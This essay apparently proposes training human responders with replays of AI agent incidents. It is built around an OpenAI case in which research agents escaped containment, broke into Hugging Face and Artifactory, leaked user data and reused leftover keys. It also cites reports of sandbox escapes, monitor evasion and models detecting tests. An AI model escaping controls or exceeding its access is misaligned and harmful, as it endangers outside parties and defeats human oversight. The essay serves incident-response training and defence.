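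The OECD monitor's entry on the Hugging Face events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), summarises them in a few AI-generated sentences, with no times of day, alerts or staff decisions. It also lists Modal, a cloud computing company, among the companies breached. According to OpenAI's later report, that intrusion took place inside one Modal customer's container, and Modal said its platform was not compromised.

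METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to hide. A facilitator could use an entry like these to build a good tabletop exercise, for example by asking participants who should call a company their agents may have broken into, and what to say. But a replay has to show responders what was on the screen at 10:15 and what had changed by 10:31, and a summary written weeks later doesn't include that detail. If a trainer invented logs to fill the gap, the exercise would be a scenario rather than a replay.

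Companies hold far more material than they publish. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes include attempts to escape sandboxes and get around monitors. Their severity varies, some of the attempts failed, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, like Anthropic, has said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

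Tens of thousands of episodes will yield far fewer replays. Some episodes come from tests in which the company was deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that was impossible to complete without escaping. In many such runs, probably nobody was paged and nobody made a decision, so half of the record a trainer needs never existed. Still, if one episode in a thousand had a complete record, the companies would have a few dozen replays, enough to start a training library.

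Preparing incident records for replay would take work. METR's team used about $400,000 in free computing credits on the Hugging Face material alone, mostly to have AI agents read it, and the agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Most incidents must be much smaller, but someone would still have to check the times and gaps in each record. Developers would also have to save null cases, which investigations of problematic behaviour would tend to leave out.

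### Redaction and access

Trajectories contain a lot of material that shouldn't circulate. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, according to Mills. Fortune (2026) describes activity that wrote a user's access key into a publicly visible log at Vanderbilt University. A researcher linked that activity to the same group of agents. An archive of such incidents could easily leak this kind of material again.

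It is better to replace each name, key and password with a consistent stand-in than to black it out. A particular key becomes "key 17" wherever it appears, including in records from other companies, so trainees can match it across records without being able to use it. Blacking out secrets is simpler, but in the Hugging Face case it would destroy the best clue, because investigators linked the two companies' incidents partly by noticing that the same credentials appeared in both. Trainers should also redact the harmless parts of the record by the same rules, or the redactions will show trainees where to look.

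Working attack methods are harder to deal with. Some of the Hugging Face trajectories amount to instructions for breaking into particular software, and the general techniques will stay useful to attackers after vendors fix the specific flaws. But a responder often has to read a command to judge whether it is an attack. If the trainer replaces the command with "the agent attempts to exploit a vulnerability", the trainee no longer has to make that judgment. Staff who would see the original command in their normal jobs could use an unredacted replay inside the company. People outside could get a redacted version, which would be easier than the original.

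Privacy also limits how long companies keep logs. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, which keeps users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its rules. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend when an investigation needs it, and longer storage for riskier uses.

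The Hugging Face dates show why keeping logs for only a short time by default would be a problem. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in 55 days after the activity of 26 May. If those research logs had been subject to a 30-day limit, the evidence from May would have expired on 25 June, two days before the port sweep. Logs of internal research runs raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations, so developers could reasonably keep them much longer. Developers could also keep the logs behind any alert that a person has looked at, whatever that person decided.

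Developers will probably have to hold the full archives, since they have the data, own the trade secrets and have a duty to protect users. Outsiders could still get access, as METR did for its investigation. OpenAI let METR's researchers read unredacted trajectories at its offices, and in exchange it could remove non-public information from what they published. It allowed them to print thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had over a hundred. METR says that, apart from exceptions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Replays could work similarly, with outside trainers and trainees coming to the archive.

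Outsiders would still depend on the company to choose what they see. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether METR and Redwood had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole period. METR's account suggests they did not. The researchers could request datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, and virtually everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They therefore had almost nothing from around the time of the May sighting or the 27 June alert, when staff made some of the decisions most worth practising. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents, and a company that expects lawsuits may also be reluctant to preserve its staff's frank messages. An outside body should at least be able to compare a replay with the raw record to confirm that nothing embarrassing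 was left out.

Agents must not be able to read the archive, wherever it is stored. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

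## What happens when the responder departs from the record?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a port sweep to agents that were using a message board, and they let the run continue. A trainee replaying that day might stop the run instead. The archive would still contain the compromise of Artifactory and the break-in at Hugging Face, but both happened after the staff let the run continue. If they had stopped it, agents in other runs might have carried on much as before, or the whole episode might have ended there. The archive can't show which, because it records only what happened after the staff's actual decision.

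An AI incident may need a branching replay, because the responder's actions can change what happens next. In a branching replay, the trainer either simulates the events that follow the responder's action or runs the agent again. A fixed replay is enough for storms, since a warning doesn't change the storm.

Some departures are harmless. A trainee who opens a different log, or opens the same one five minutes sooner, changes nothing the agent could notice, and the replay can continue as long as the archive holds that log. Revoking a credential or isolating a machine, however, changes what the agent can do next.

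### How soon trainees leave the record

Suppose an incident contains *k* decisions that affect later events, and at each one the trainee makes the same choice as the original responder with probability *p*. If the choices are independent, the share of replays that still match the record after *k* decisions is *p* to the power *k*.

| Chance of matching each decision | On the record after 5 decisions | After 10 decisions |
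|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |

A trainee who agrees with the original responder four times out of five will, on average, first depart at the fifth decision.

Real trainees differ in how often they match the original responder. If half of them match each decision with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7, the average is still 0.8, but 19% of the replays stay on the record for ten decisions instead of 11%. More than nine in ten of those replays come from the group that matches more often.

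A replay is accurate only while the trainee does what the original responders did. This is a problem because many incidents worth replaying went badly, and in some of them the original responders made mistakes. When a trainee avoids one of those mistakes, the record can't show what would have happened next, even though that decision is the one the exercise was supposed to teach.

### Letting the recording run on

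The simplest way to handle a departure is to ignore it. Developers of self-driving cars often do this, and they know what goes wrong. They record real drives, then test new driving software in a simulation where it controls the car that made the recording. In log replay, every other vehicle follows its recorded path. The simulation is almost perfectly realistic as long as the software drives as the original driver did, but if it brakes sooner, the car behind can't react and may drive into it.

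*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the public driving simulator nuPlan, warns that log replay "quickly diverges" from reality once the driving software departs from the recording. nuPlan therefore also offers reactive cars, which start with their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the surrounding traffic using a simple formula. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording because they are often uncooperative and hard to model. An AI agent trying to get around a control is also uncooperative, and it has many more options than a pedestrian.

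In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested log replay on 2,636 cases built from nuPlan's recordings, in which the test car leaves its recorded path by turning another way, shifting sideways or changing speed. Each case covers one second of recorded history and eight seconds of simulation. Under log replay, the test car collided with at least one other road user in 83% of cases. The researchers chose cases that would cause conflicts, so the collision rate in ordinary tests must be lower.

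Models trained on recorded traffic then controlled the other vehicles. Under log replay, the other vehicles had been at fault in an average of 0.98 collisions per case, and the best models cut this to about 0.14. But models that imitated recordings well could still react poorly. One of them, CATK, caused about 0.01 such collisions per case when it controlled every vehicle, including the test car. When the test car departed from the record on its own, the figure was 15 times higher. A trainer who builds a simulated AI agent should therefore test it on responses that never appeared in the recordings.

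Log replay might still rank driving software correctly even when it gets individual scenes wrong. *NAVSIM* (2024) compared scores from a low-compute, non-reactive test with results from 15-second simulations in which the software drove throughout. The two agreed about equally well whether the other cars in the longer simulations followed the recording or reacted, possibly because both versions were similarly difficult. Some developers also have good reasons to keep log replay. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains driving software using the human driver's recorded path as a reference, which would no longer be sensible if the other cars changed their behaviour.

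Log replay suits incident response less well than it suits driving. Much of the traffic around a car would probably do roughly the same thing however that car drove, whereas a responder stops an agent to change what happens next. If a trainee revokes an agent's credentials at 10:40 and the log shows the agent using them at 10:45, the trainee may decide that the exercise is broken or, worse, that revoking credentials doesn't work.

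### Stopping, or asking someone what happens next

A trainer can stop the replay at the first departure and discuss it. This adds no error, since everything the trainee has seen up to then really happened, but the trainee misses the rest of the incident. If trainees match the record at each decision with probability 0.8, about nine in ten would depart before the end of a ten-decision incident.

The trainer can still use the later decisions by returning the trainee to the record, explaining that the real team let the run continue and asking the trainee to take over from there. Every trainee then faces all ten decisions with the same evidence. However, they also learn what the real team chose, which may give away what is coming, and they have to work from a decision they argued against. Having to do so isn't so unrealistic, because anyone who takes over a shift inherits decisions like that.

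It would be better for the replay to stop at every important decision, even when the trainee and the original responder agree. If it stops only after departures, trainees will soon learn that a stop means they chose differently.

Google's engineers use a facilitator to keep the exercise going. In their Wheel of Misfortune, one person presents a failure, an engineer says what they would check or change, and the facilitator says what happens. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, a book chapter by people at Google, recommends this kind of role-play and suggests re-creating the team's own past incidents. In an account published by Google Cloud, an engineer describes taking part in weekly sessions before handling their first real incident.

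The method mainly requires an expert's time. *Wheel of Misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021) describes how a UK government team adopted it for a platform that hosts public services. The team's technical lead worked out beforehand how the platform could fail, how each failure would affect users, and how to fix it. Someone who knows a platform that well can reliably say what happens when a trainee restarts a server. Predicting what an AI agent will do after losing its credentials is much harder, and the facilitator may have to guess.

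Facilitators will also guess differently, so two trainees who make the same choice may face different consequences. Writing the consequences in advance would be fairer, but five decisions with three options each lead to 3⁵ = 243 endings. A trainer would have to merge most of them.

Language models could do some of this work, particularly when a trainee asks a colleague something that nobody asked during the incident. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom simulation of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Language models play five colleagues, including a network specialist and someone who manages accounts and access. The simulator stores whether each alert is a real incident or a false alarm, and generates suitable findings for each role. The language model then conveys those findings in conversation, under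 instructions not to reveal whether the alert is real. A student who asks about a suspicious login might hear that several failed attempts came before an unusual success, and that the authentication records are worth checking.

A trainer could adapt this to a recorded incident by giving each simulated colleague only what the real person knew at that moment. In the 27 June case, a trainee could then ask whether other teams had seen the message board before, and one could mention the sighting in May. But the model may invent an answer when the archive doesn't hold one. Higgins and colleagues concede that prompts can't guarantee consistent behaviour, and some of their students complained of vague or inconsistent replies.

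EduSOC doesn't yet handle departures that change events. Its alerts are synthetic, and its developers list simulating the consequences of containment as future work. There is also little evidence that students learn from it. Fifty students took the same ten-question test before and after a session of about 90 minutes, and their average score rose from 6.50 to 7.38, but the study had no comparison group. Nearly all of the gain came from 19 postgraduate security students, who improved by almost two points, while the undergraduates' scores barely changed.

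### Running the agent again

A developer may be able to run an agent again, which is impossible with a storm. To do this, the developer would save the agent's working environment and context (the text the model was working from) at intervals during the original run. When a trainee departs from the record, the trainer restores the save from that moment, applies the trainee's action and lets the agent continue.

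*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an exact condition for a good save. Let *s* be the state of the environment, σ(*s*) the saved copy, and ρ(σ(*s*)) the state restored from that copy. The environment is "forkable" at horizon *h* if any fixed sequence of *h* actions leads to the same distribution of trajectories from ρ(σ(*s*)) as from *s*. The condition compares distributions because the same actions might not produce the same result twice, even from the original state. The horizon matters because a copy can behave correctly for ten actions and fail on the eleventh, when a program looks for a file that nobody saved.

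Researchers have built much of the machinery for other purposes, mostly for training and testing agents:

- *SPROUT* (2026) saves the files and the matching context after each of a coding agent's turns, and can start several continuations from one save without letting them interfere with each other. To make this work, it forbids the agent to leave programs running in the background.
- *Planarian* (2026) saves running programs as well as files. It can't save the state of an outside service, so it records actions that would undo the agent's changes there.
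- *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves everything just before each reply from a simulated user, so that a tester can substitute a different reply. A trainer needs almost the same thing, with the responder in the user's place.

These methods would be hard to apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI can't restore another company's servers to their state on 11 July. Deleting a file that an agent uploaded doesn't help if someone has already downloaded it. The agents were also exchanging messages, so a trainer would have to restore every agent active at that moment together, or some would receive replies to messages they hadn't sent.

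Even a perfectly restored saved state doesn't determine what the agent will do next. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents on web tasks in *Repair or Resample?*. They set the model's temperature to zero, which should make its output as predictable as possible. When they reran a task from the beginning, the same failure appeared 68% of the time, but it appeared in all three attempts for only 41% of the cases.

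They then tried replaying the record up to the step where the failure began. Their system restarts the agents, checks that each request matches the recorded one, and returns the recorded answer until it reaches that step, where it switches to live answers. This reproduced the failure 81% of the time, and in all three attempts for 52% of cases. Most of these replays reused only two or three recorded steps, but the advantage over a full rerun was larger when there were more steps to reuse, which is encouraging for long incidents.

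Successful runs were just as unstable. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. So if a trainee revokes a credential and the agent then gives up, a single rerun can't show whether the agent would have given up anyway.

A trainer therefore needs many reruns. If the true chance of harm after an action is *q*, the standard error of the estimate from *n* reruns is √(*q*(1−*q*)/*n*). With *q* = 30% and 20 reruns, that is about 10 percentage points, so the estimate could easily come out at 15% or 45%. A hundred reruns would cut the standard error to about 5 points. If 20 reruns all end harmlessly, the true chance of harm could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

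The reruns also have to be ready in time. A trainee can't wait while a hundred copies of an agent work through the next hour, so the trainer would have to run the most likely responses beforehand and show the trainee one typical result. An unexpected response would still need a facilitator.

### Why a rerun may mislead

If the developer has replaced the model since the incident, a rerun with the new model can't show what the old one would have done. The rerun may still be good training, because the next incident will probably involve the new model. The trainer should make clear which model's behavior the exercise shows.

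In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took recorded ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. The prediction was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the rerun and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

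Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the responses, which they have since corrected. The result suggests that trainers should put at least as much effort into the agent's surroundings as into finding the original model.

Those surroundings change when outside services do. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request normally during the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. A trainer can avoid this by simulating the outside world, and for a dangerous agent there may be no alternative. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems during a test could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

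Their solution was to have another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator ran without these resources. However, the original trajectory is less useful when the new run takes a very different path, as it probably would after a trainee shuts off an agent's access.

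The agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, perhaps better. Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to tell tests from ordinary use. It flagged at least 98.9% of conversations in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. Reruns that began with real conversations looked much more like real use, which is a good argument for starting from a recording. But in those reruns the model wrote only its next response. An agent that works for hours in a sealed copy of the internet has many more chances to notice something odd, such as news sites with no stories after the day of the incident.

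A trainer can check for all these errors by first running the branch with the original responder's decision and comparing the results with what the archive shows happened next. If the reruns rarely resemble the record, there is little reason to trust them about a decision that nobody made. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the other branches are right, since the driving models that imitated recordings well still reacted poorly.

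### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published a worked example of branching replay built from real crashes, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 after excluding those with no usable records or map and those outside the conditions in which Waymo's cars then drove, such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

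An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its own software. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, the driver who had to react.

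Waymo's software departs from the record long before the crash. If the original driver was speeding, the software would reach the junction later, miss the other car, and get credit for avoiding a crash only because it arrived later. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the timing so that the two cars would collide if neither reacted. A trainer could similarly make sure that each trainee reaches the critical alert, whatever they did earlier.

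They also assumed that the other driver never reacted, even if the real driver had braked, which made the test harder. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result, although the outcomes hardly varied.

When Waymo's software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes, mostly by doing things like stopping at red lights and staying in its lane. When it replaced the responding driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four less severe (10%). The other three (8%) turned out the same, and in all of them another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) shows the software in both roles in one crash. It stops when it replaces the speeding driver who ran a red light. When it replaces the driver with the green light, it predicts that the speeding car won't stop and slows down to let it pass.

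Trainers would recognise the study's limits. It used only one reconstruction of each crash, though the evidence often allowed several, and it left out most of the surrounding traffic because nobody had recorded it. Waymo was also testing its own product against drivers who had all been in fatal crashes, an easy standard to beat. The same problem arises if an AI developer compares trainees with the people who handled its worst incidents.

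A follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a tougher comparison. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who watches the danger more consistently than any real person could. The software prevented collisions in 12 of the 16 conflicts, and the model driver in 10. This gap is much smaller than the 2021 results might have suggested, and with only 16 cases it could easily be due to chance.

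Waymo (2026) has since described a system that can start from a recorded drive and generate what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect on a different route. Waymo says that methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene fail when the new route strays too far, because parts of the scene were never observed. It says its own system stays realistic in those cases. Realistic sensor data is useful for testing, but it doesn't establish what the other drivers would have done.

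The best check has come from driving on real roads. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the company's benchmark for human drivers. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

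These totals partly match the pattern in the 2021 simulations, though they don't test them directly. The only simulated crashes that the software failed to improve were those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. On real roads, injury crashes between two vehicles at junctions have fallen by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes have fallen by 48%, the smallest drop of any type. AI developers will have far fewer real incidents to compare with their simulations.

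## How can a responder's performance be scored?

A replay score should measure more than whether the trainee stopped the agent, because a trainee who stops every agent without opening a log would get full marks on that measure alone. Weather services faced the same problem with storm warnings, and they use three measures together to address it: probability of detection, false alarm ratio and lead time.

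### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a trainee works through 20 replays. Ten are real incidents and ten are null cases, in which nothing serious happened.

| | Real incident | Null case |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee stopped the agent | 8 hits | 4 false alarms |
| Trainee let the agent run | 2 misses | 6 correct decisions to continue |

Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

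False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 4 ÷ 12 = 33%

The false alarm ratio is the share of the trainee's stops that were needless. It is easy to confuse with the share of null cases that the trainee stopped, which is 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the warning. If a forecaster warns at 18:40 and the tornado touches down at 18:52, the lead time is 12 minutes.

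A responder can usually improve one of these numbers by letting another get worse. If it acts sooner, it gains lead time but has less evidence, so it raises more false alarms. The US National Weather Service therefore sets goals for all three. It aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, with an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). The agency could meet these goals even if seven in ten of its tornado warnings were false alarms. An AI developer would probably not accept that ratio if each false alarm stopped a large research project.

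### Timing a response

It helps to split an AI responder's response time into the time it takes to notice, decide and halt. In the earlier example, an agent copies a password file at 10:02, the log entry arrives at 10:15, and the on-call staff get a page at 10:34. Suppose the trainee finds the command at 10:41 and decides at 10:58 to stop the agent, and the system halts it 35 seconds later. In the recording, the agent uses the passwords to enter another company's server at 11:10.

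- Time to notice is 26 minutes, from 10:15 to 10:41. The first 19 passed before the page, so only seven of them reflect on the trainee.
- Time to decide is 17 minutes.
- Time to halt is 35 seconds.
- Lead time is 11 minutes and 25 seconds, from the halt to the recorded break-in.

Scoring by lead time assumes that the halt would have prevented the break-in. A fixed replay can't confirm that, since the agent might already have passed the passwords to another agent.

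False alarms lead to needless halts, so trainers should count them and record how much work each one would have interrupted. Stopping one run for an hour and suspending every run that can reach the internet would each count as one false alarm, but the second would interrupt far more work.

The hardest part of timing a response is deciding when to start counting. Hamed Silatani runs Uptime Labs, a company that sells simulated software outages as training. In The VOID's *When Uptime Met Downtime*, a podcast episode about a real outage of the company's own platform, he wonders whether to count from when his team noticed a problem or from when it affected customers. A colleague had spotted a minor internal fault, and within about 90 minutes the whole platform was offline. The incident lasted about four and a half hours from the first sign, but only about three from the full outage. Conference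 slides published by USENIX, a computing association, describe a similar pattern in another real incident, where people noticed something abnormal and watched it get worse before deciding that it was serious.

In the Hugging Face case, the measured response time depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July, which was the same day as the alert that prompted the investigation, eight days after the breach, 22 days after the port sweep and 54 days after a team first saw the message board. All four figures are correct. The first can help assess the people who handled the alert, while the last is more useful for judging how information moved around the company. A trainer should choose the starting point before anyone attempts the replay and use the same one for every responder.

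### How a definition can flatter

Even a measure as simple as lead time depends on how it is defined. On 13 December 2022, a tornado near Dallas and Fort Worth stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the National Weather Service issued a warning seven minutes after it touched down. Bewley and colleagues calculate that the lead time was 0 minutes by one definition and 2.65 minutes by the official one.

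The older definition compares the warning with the moment the tornado began. A late warning scores zero. Since October 2007, the agency has instead divided the tornado's path into one-minute steps, calculated a lead time for each and taken the average. Steps without a warning count as zero. The arithmetic for the Texas tornado appears to be:

1. A 16-minute path has 17 points, from minute 0 to minute 16.
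2. The points from minute 0 to minute 7 score zero, because the warning had not come or had only just come.
3. The points from minute 8 to minute 16 score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, which adds up to 45.
4. The average is 45 ÷ 17 = 2.65 minutes.

The newer method makes sense because someone living at the far end of the path did get nine minutes' notice, which the older definition doesn't count. But the agency kept publishing the older definition next to figures calculated by the newer method. Bewley and colleagues found that the newer method had raised the agency's average lead time by 12%, or 0.85 minutes, so readers of its public reports got an overly favourable picture.

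An AI developer could do the same thing by accident. Suppose a recording shows an agent breaking into 17 servers, one a minute, and a trainee stops it seven minutes after the first break-in. The lead time averaged over the 17 servers is again 2.65 minutes, and a reader could take that to mean the trainee acted before the first break-in. It would be clearer to report that the trainee stopped the agent after seven minutes, with nine servers still untouched.

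Leaving out the misses also inflates a team's average lead time. If the trainee in the first table averaged 12 minutes' lead time on the eight incidents they caught, counting the two misses as zero lowers the average to 9.6. Without the zeros, a team that catches only slow and obvious incidents can look quicker than one that also catches some difficult ones.

### What null cases add

On a set of ten real incidents and ten null cases, a trainee who stops every agent has a false alarm ratio of 50%. *Simulated NWS Tornado Warning Decisions Using Rapid-Scan Radar Data*, by Heinselman, LaDue and colleagues, used the same baseline in a 2012 experiment. Twelve forecasters each worked four archived storms, two of which produced tornadoes. Eleven of them had false alarm ratios below 50%, which is better than they could have done by warning on every storm.

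The baseline depends on the mix of cases. The trainee in the first table stopped 80% of real incidents and 40% of null cases. With 40 null cases instead of ten, the same trainee would have 8 hits and 16 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 67%, with no change in skill. Trainers should therefore compare false alarm ratios only between people who worked the same set, and should also report the share of null cases stopped, which doesn't depend on the mix. Real incidents are much rarer in live monitoring than in any sensible training set, and this rarity causes particular trouble for automated monitors.

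Forecasters can find null cases hard. In a 2015 experiment, 26 of 30 forecasters issued severe thunderstorm warnings for a storm that produced no reports of severe weather, and 16 did so for another such storm. If the experiment had included only storms that turned severe, these forecasters' readiness to warn would have looked like skill.

People also expect something to happen in an exercise. *Exploring Impacts of Rapid-Scan Radar Data on NWS Warning Decisions*, by Heinselman, LaDue and Lazrus, reports this expectation among forecasters in 2010, even though they had practised beforehand on both severe and quiet storms. It recommends including null cases and telling participants that a case may or may not contain severe weather. It would be sensible not to tell trainees how many cases are null, because someone who has stopped five agents in a row might then look for an excuse to let the sixth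 run.

Someone also has to establish that nothing serious happened in a null case. OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that the ExploitGym run behind the port sweep did not need to stop. A trainer who filed the episode a week later might well have labelled it null, but the Hugging Face breach came the week after that. Developers should wait before labelling a case null, and check whether it was connected to any later incidents.

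### What the radar experiments found

The most useful evidence on scoring comes from a series of experiments at the National Severe Storms Laboratory in Oklahoma. Researchers there tested whether forecasters would issue better warnings with phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can rescan a storm in about a minute, compared with four to six minutes for the standard radar. Forecasters worked archived storms in simulated real time, some with the fast data and others with the same data slowed down. The experiments also show how much a replay score can depend on the choice of cases and scoring rules.

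In 2010, six pairs of forecasters worked the same storm, which had produced a weak tornado lasting about three minutes. Three pairs received a new scan every 43 seconds, and the other three every four and a half minutes. The pairs with slower scans issued tornado warnings with lead times of 4.6, 0 and 0 minutes. Two of the pairs with faster scans had lead times of 18.6 and 11.5 minutes. The third issued its tornado warning too late, probably just after the tornado had ended.

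That third pair still got credit for six minutes' lead time because it had earlier issued a severe thunderstorm warning out of concern about wind. The Weather Service's general rules count a tornado inside such a warning as a success. The fast-data pairs also issued two false alarms, while the slow-data pairs issued none. Heinselman and colleagues suggest that faster data may lead to more false alarms, or that people may be more willing to issue warnings in an experiment.

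One of the zeros resulted mostly from trouble with software. A slow-data pair decided to issue a warning, then spent about six minutes struggling to enter the storm's motion into a program they didn't know well. By the time they finished, a new scan made the storm look weaker, so they decided not to issue the warning. The researchers estimate that the pair would otherwise have had about six minutes of lead time. Each group had only three pairs, so a software problem that affects one pair can change the result of the experiment.

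In 2013, twelve forecasters each worked two hail and wind storms alone. *Phased Array Radar Innovative Sensing Experiment 2013* (Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues, 2015) reports a median lead time of 21.5 minutes with one-minute updates and 17.3 minutes with five-minute updates. The p-value was 0.025, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 40 if update speed made no difference. *A Qualitative Analysis of NWS Forecasters’ Use of Phased-Array Radar Data* (Bowden and Heinselman, 2016) reports that the group with one-minute updates noticed significantly more in both storms, based on an analysis of the forecasters' own accounts of their decisions.

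The 2015 experiment, reported by Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues in *Forecaster Performance and Workload*, was much bigger. Its 30 forecasters each worked nine storms and used all three update speeds. The median lead times were 17 minutes with one-minute updates, 14.5 with two-minute updates and 13.6 with five-minute updates. Lead times were longer with faster updates, as expected, but the p-value was 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Detection rose from 80% with the slowest updates to 87% with the fastest, and the false alarm ratio barely changed, from 38% to 36%.

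The researchers then kept only the first severe event in each storm and dropped two storms in which update speed had made little difference. The medians became 14.5, 10.5 and 5.5 minutes (p = 0.0013). This is weak confirmation, since removing storms that showed no effect is bound to make the effect look stronger. It was reasonable to study first events separately, because they are the hardest to warn of, but the researchers would have needed to choose the analysis before seeing the results.

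The results for the three tornado storms show why the choice of cases matters so much:

| Storm | Tornadoes detected, 1-minute data | 2-minute data | 5-minute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief tornado in a line of storms | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Weak tornado in a cluster of storms | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Three tornadoes from a classic rotating storm | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An experiment using only the second storm would have shown that fast radar greatly improves tornado warnings, while one using only the first or third would have shown almost no effect on detection. Recruiting another 30 forecasters would measure the effect in these three storms more precisely, but would help little in predicting the effect in a fourth storm.

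The same problem applies to scoring one person. A responder who calls a stop in eight of ten real incidents has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. An AI developer with a dozen good replays can use them to find out what its staff struggle with, but it shouldn't use them to rank staff or decide who may go on call.

Wilson and colleagues also measured mental workload by having forecasters watch a video of their session after each storm and rate their effort at five-minute intervals. Most felt relaxed or comfortable, but those with the fastest data reported high or excessive workload about twice as often as those with slower data. The ratings needed explanations, since one forecaster gave three ratings of "excessive" because of needing the bathroom.

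### Right action, wrong reason

In 2015, Wilson and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule than the one used in 2010. A tornado inside a severe thunderstorm warning counted as a miss and did not make the warning a success, so the severe thunderstorm warning that was credited with six minutes of lead time in 2010 would have received none. Hail inside a tornado warning counted as a detected event, but the warning still counted as a false alarm.

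Scores for AI responders should separate detection from diagnosis. Suppose a trainee locks an account because it believes an outsider has stolen the password, when the company's own agent is using the account. The lock closes one route, but the agent is still running and may find another. A trainer could give the trainee credit for detection but not for diagnosis.

*Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data on Forecaster Performance* (Bowden, Heinselman and colleagues, 2015) divided warning decisions into detecting severe weather, identifying it, and identifying it again as the storm changed. It also recorded whether forecasters were confident as well as correct, and called decisions that were both "mastery". Trainers could ask AI responders for the probability of trouble at each decision. A responder that stops an agent at 55% has judged the situation differently from one that stops it at 95%,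 even though both score a hit.

### Many people, one case

The experiments above split forecasters among several conditions. A trainer can also give many people the same case and data, so that any difference between their results must come from the people or from luck.

In the 2015 storm cluster, the ten working forecasters who had the fastest data saw identical radar images, but their lead times varied widely. Four warned of the tornado 25 to 36 minutes ahead, four warned less than ten minutes ahead, and two had no lead time.

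The cloud version of the Weather Service's simulator makes this kind of comparison easier because it can export each trainee's warnings automatically for later scoring. Zwink and colleagues found unexpected variation in when forecasters issued tornado warnings for classic rotating storms, based on 193 cloud replays from forecast offices in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas. These storms should be among the easier ones to recognise, so the variation is a reason not to assume that trained people will respond alike to a textbook case. The project summary gives no figures for the spread.

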